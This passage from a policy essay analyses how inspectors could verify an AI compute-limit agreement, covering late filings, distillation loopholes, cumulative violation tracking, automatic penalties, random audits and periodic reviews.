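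Late declarations are the hardest to interpret, because honest companies will file late too. A delay of a few days matters little for a run that lasts three months, but if a cluster can pass the limit in three days, inspectors might not hear about the run until it is over. Inspectors should judge lateness by how much computing the developer could have done during the delay.

### Would distillation be a breach?

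Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In 2026 the United States and China were in dispute over the distillation of foreign models. Whether distillation would violate an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits.

Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from a foreign model with 100 billion parameters. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so producing 10 billion takes about 2 × 10^21 operations. The developer then uses 10^22 operations to train its own model on these tokens. Under the drafted clause, the new model's total is 1.2 × 10^22 operations, about an eighth of the level at which the developer would have to declare it.

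The foreign model may have taken 9 × 10^23 operations to train, but none of these count toward the distilled model's total. Under the clause, a model inherits another model's count only if it starts from that model's parameters, and a distilled model is trained on outputs instead. The clause therefore has a gap that allows distillation. Distillation could still breach a capability limit, under which the new model would be illegal if it could do forbidden things, however the developer had made it. The developer might also have broken the foreign company's terms of use, but that would be a matter for the two companies unless the agreement covered it.

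A government that calls a gap in the agreement a breach is inventing a rule after the event, and its rival can do the same. It is safer to take the gap to the joint commission and agree on a rule that applies from then on.

It is hard to write a rule that counts a teacher model's training toward the limit on models distilled from it. If the teacher's full count were added to every distilled model's, a developer could break the limit by training on ordinary web pages, many of which now contain text from AI models. A narrower rule might require developers to declare any collection of more than a billion tokens from one foreign model. But a developer could open 1,000 accounts and take 10 million tokens through each. The foreign company would then have to work out which accounts belonged together, and would sometimes accuse innocent customers.

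The two governments would also disagree about whom the rule favoured. A ban on distillation protects whichever country has the stronger models, and the other country might see it as an attempt to make that lead permanent. They would have to settle this when they negotiate the agreement, since inspectors can't do so by interpreting the text.

### A running account that both sides can see

The most direct answer to slicing is to add up the violations. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) suggests that whether this deters them depends on who can see the total. In the paper's model, one player takes part of a disputed prize, and the other, who gets only an imperfect signal of how much was taken, decides whether to accept or fight. When the game repeats and both players see a sufficiently informative signal, a trip-wire can deter excessive claims. The second player fights whenever the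 signal passes a set level, and if that player ever fails to fight, both know that deterrence has broken down. When only the second player sees the signal, deterrence is impossible under a wide range of strategies.

A running total in an intelligence agency's files would therefore deter less than one that both governments can read.

Poor measurement also makes conflict more likely. In the one-round version of Wolitzky's model, if the error follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is a share *θ* of the prize, the chance of conflict in the most peaceful equilibrium is 1 − Φ(z), where *z* solves

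φ(z) / Φ(z) = θ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The chance of conflict is about 4.5 percent when the error is 10 percent of the prize, and about 30 percent when the error is 50 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a crude account can be dangerous.

Errors can accumulate in a running total just as violations do. Inspectors can avoid this for chips by recounting the whole stock each time, but they cannot go back and remeasure a past month's computing. Suppose honest reports of monthly computing have a typical random error of 3 percent of the monthly allowance. After ten reports, the typical error in the total is 3 × √10, or about 9.5 percent of one month's allowance. If the cumulative limit is fixed at 10 percent of one month's allowance, an honest party would be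 over it at the tenth report about 15 percent of the time.

Monitors can catch small, repeated violations by tracking each party's cumulative excess and letting the alarm threshold grow with the square root of the number of reports. The total random error grows at that rate, but a party that exceeds its monthly allowance by 5 percent every month accumulates an excess of half a month's allowance in ten months. With the threshold at 2.5 times the typical error, this party will usually trigger the alarm by the third month, but honest operators across 400 facilities would also set off about 30 false alarms a year. A threshold of 3.5 times the typical error cuts false alarms to about one a year but usually delays detection until the fifth month.

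### Small automatic penalties

Friedrich and Mackiewicz propose that a new ceasefire in Ukraine should trigger automatic economic sanctions once violations pass an agreed threshold. A party making small, repeated violations would try to stay just below any such threshold, so the threshold should apply to the running total. Each violation below it should also carry a small penalty, because otherwise a party could commit the early violations without consequence.

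One possibility is to deduct twice the overrun from a developer's computing allowance for the next month. A developer that exceeds its allowance by 5 percent in March would get 10 percent less in April. Nobody would have to prove intent or decide whether a small overrun justifies a crisis. A deduction is also better than a fine, which would let a rich company buy extra computing.

Schelling gives an example of how mild, steady pressure can work for the defender. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and threatened to treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. In June 1945 President Truman stopped all further supplies to the French army until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies and gave in.

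Automatic penalties also affect honest parties. With the same 3 percent error, a developer that aimed exactly at its allowance would appear to exceed it by an average of 1.2 percent a month, and would lose 2.4 percent of its allowance. Most developers would aim slightly lower, which is tolerable. But the rule would also punish a hospital that needed extra computing in an emergency, unless someone could grant exceptions. A developer that wanted more computing would then start applying for exceptions, so any exceptions granted should count towards the running total too.

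### Random audits

Schelling suggested that a country which can't defend every inch of a vague line might gain a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", and compared this to booby traps placed at random. Applying this literally to AI would be reckless, because a government that suddenly retaliated over a minor violation might start the race it was trying to prevent.

Random audits keep the unpredictability without the excessive response. They work especially well against slicing because the violator has to avoid selection many times. If inspectors audit one in ten minor discrepancies in depth, the chance that they examine at least one slice in a series of ten is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). If they audit one in five, it is 89 percent. Random selection also makes probing less informative, since a developer that isn't audited can't tell whether inspectors missed the violation or noticed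 it but didn't select it.

Even a random audit can look like an accusation if one country's companies are drawn more often, so both governments should be able to check that the draw was random. Each audit also exposes some of a company's secrets, so a high audit rate may be unacceptable even to companies that comply.

### Margins and reviews

Requiring developers to declare training runs in a band below the legal limit gives inspectors more time, but a developer can cross the band in small steps too. If its first run is 10 percent below the limit and each later run is 5 percent larger than the last, its fourth run breaks the limit. If it starts at a tenth of the limit, it needs 48 increases to break it. A wide band gives far more warning, but it also requires declarations from many developers that don't intend to approach the limit, and some of them would train smaller models to avoid the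 paperwork.

The other remedies work best on things inspectors can count. A periodic review can catch patterns that no single total reveals, such as a company reclassifying work every time inspectors install a new sensor. Every six months, a team could review each company's record and compare late filings, changes of category and unexplained errors across all its sites.

Reviewers who look for patterns will also find some that arise by chance. An honest facility has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten errors in a row in its own favour, but among 400 honest facilities there is about a one in three chance that at least one will. Reviewers should therefore treat a suspicious pattern as grounds for an audit, and use evidence from after the review to decide whether it was real, because the pattern that drew their attention may have been a coincidence.

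Reviews also let the parties close gaps, like the one for distillation, without renegotiating the whole agreement. Frequent changes would make it hard for developers to plan and bring back the problems of constant renegotiation. The parties could therefore limit each review to gaps that inspectors had documented since the last one, and give developers a few months to adjust. As with the original limit, an early cut-off date would keep developers from rushing to use a gap before it closes.
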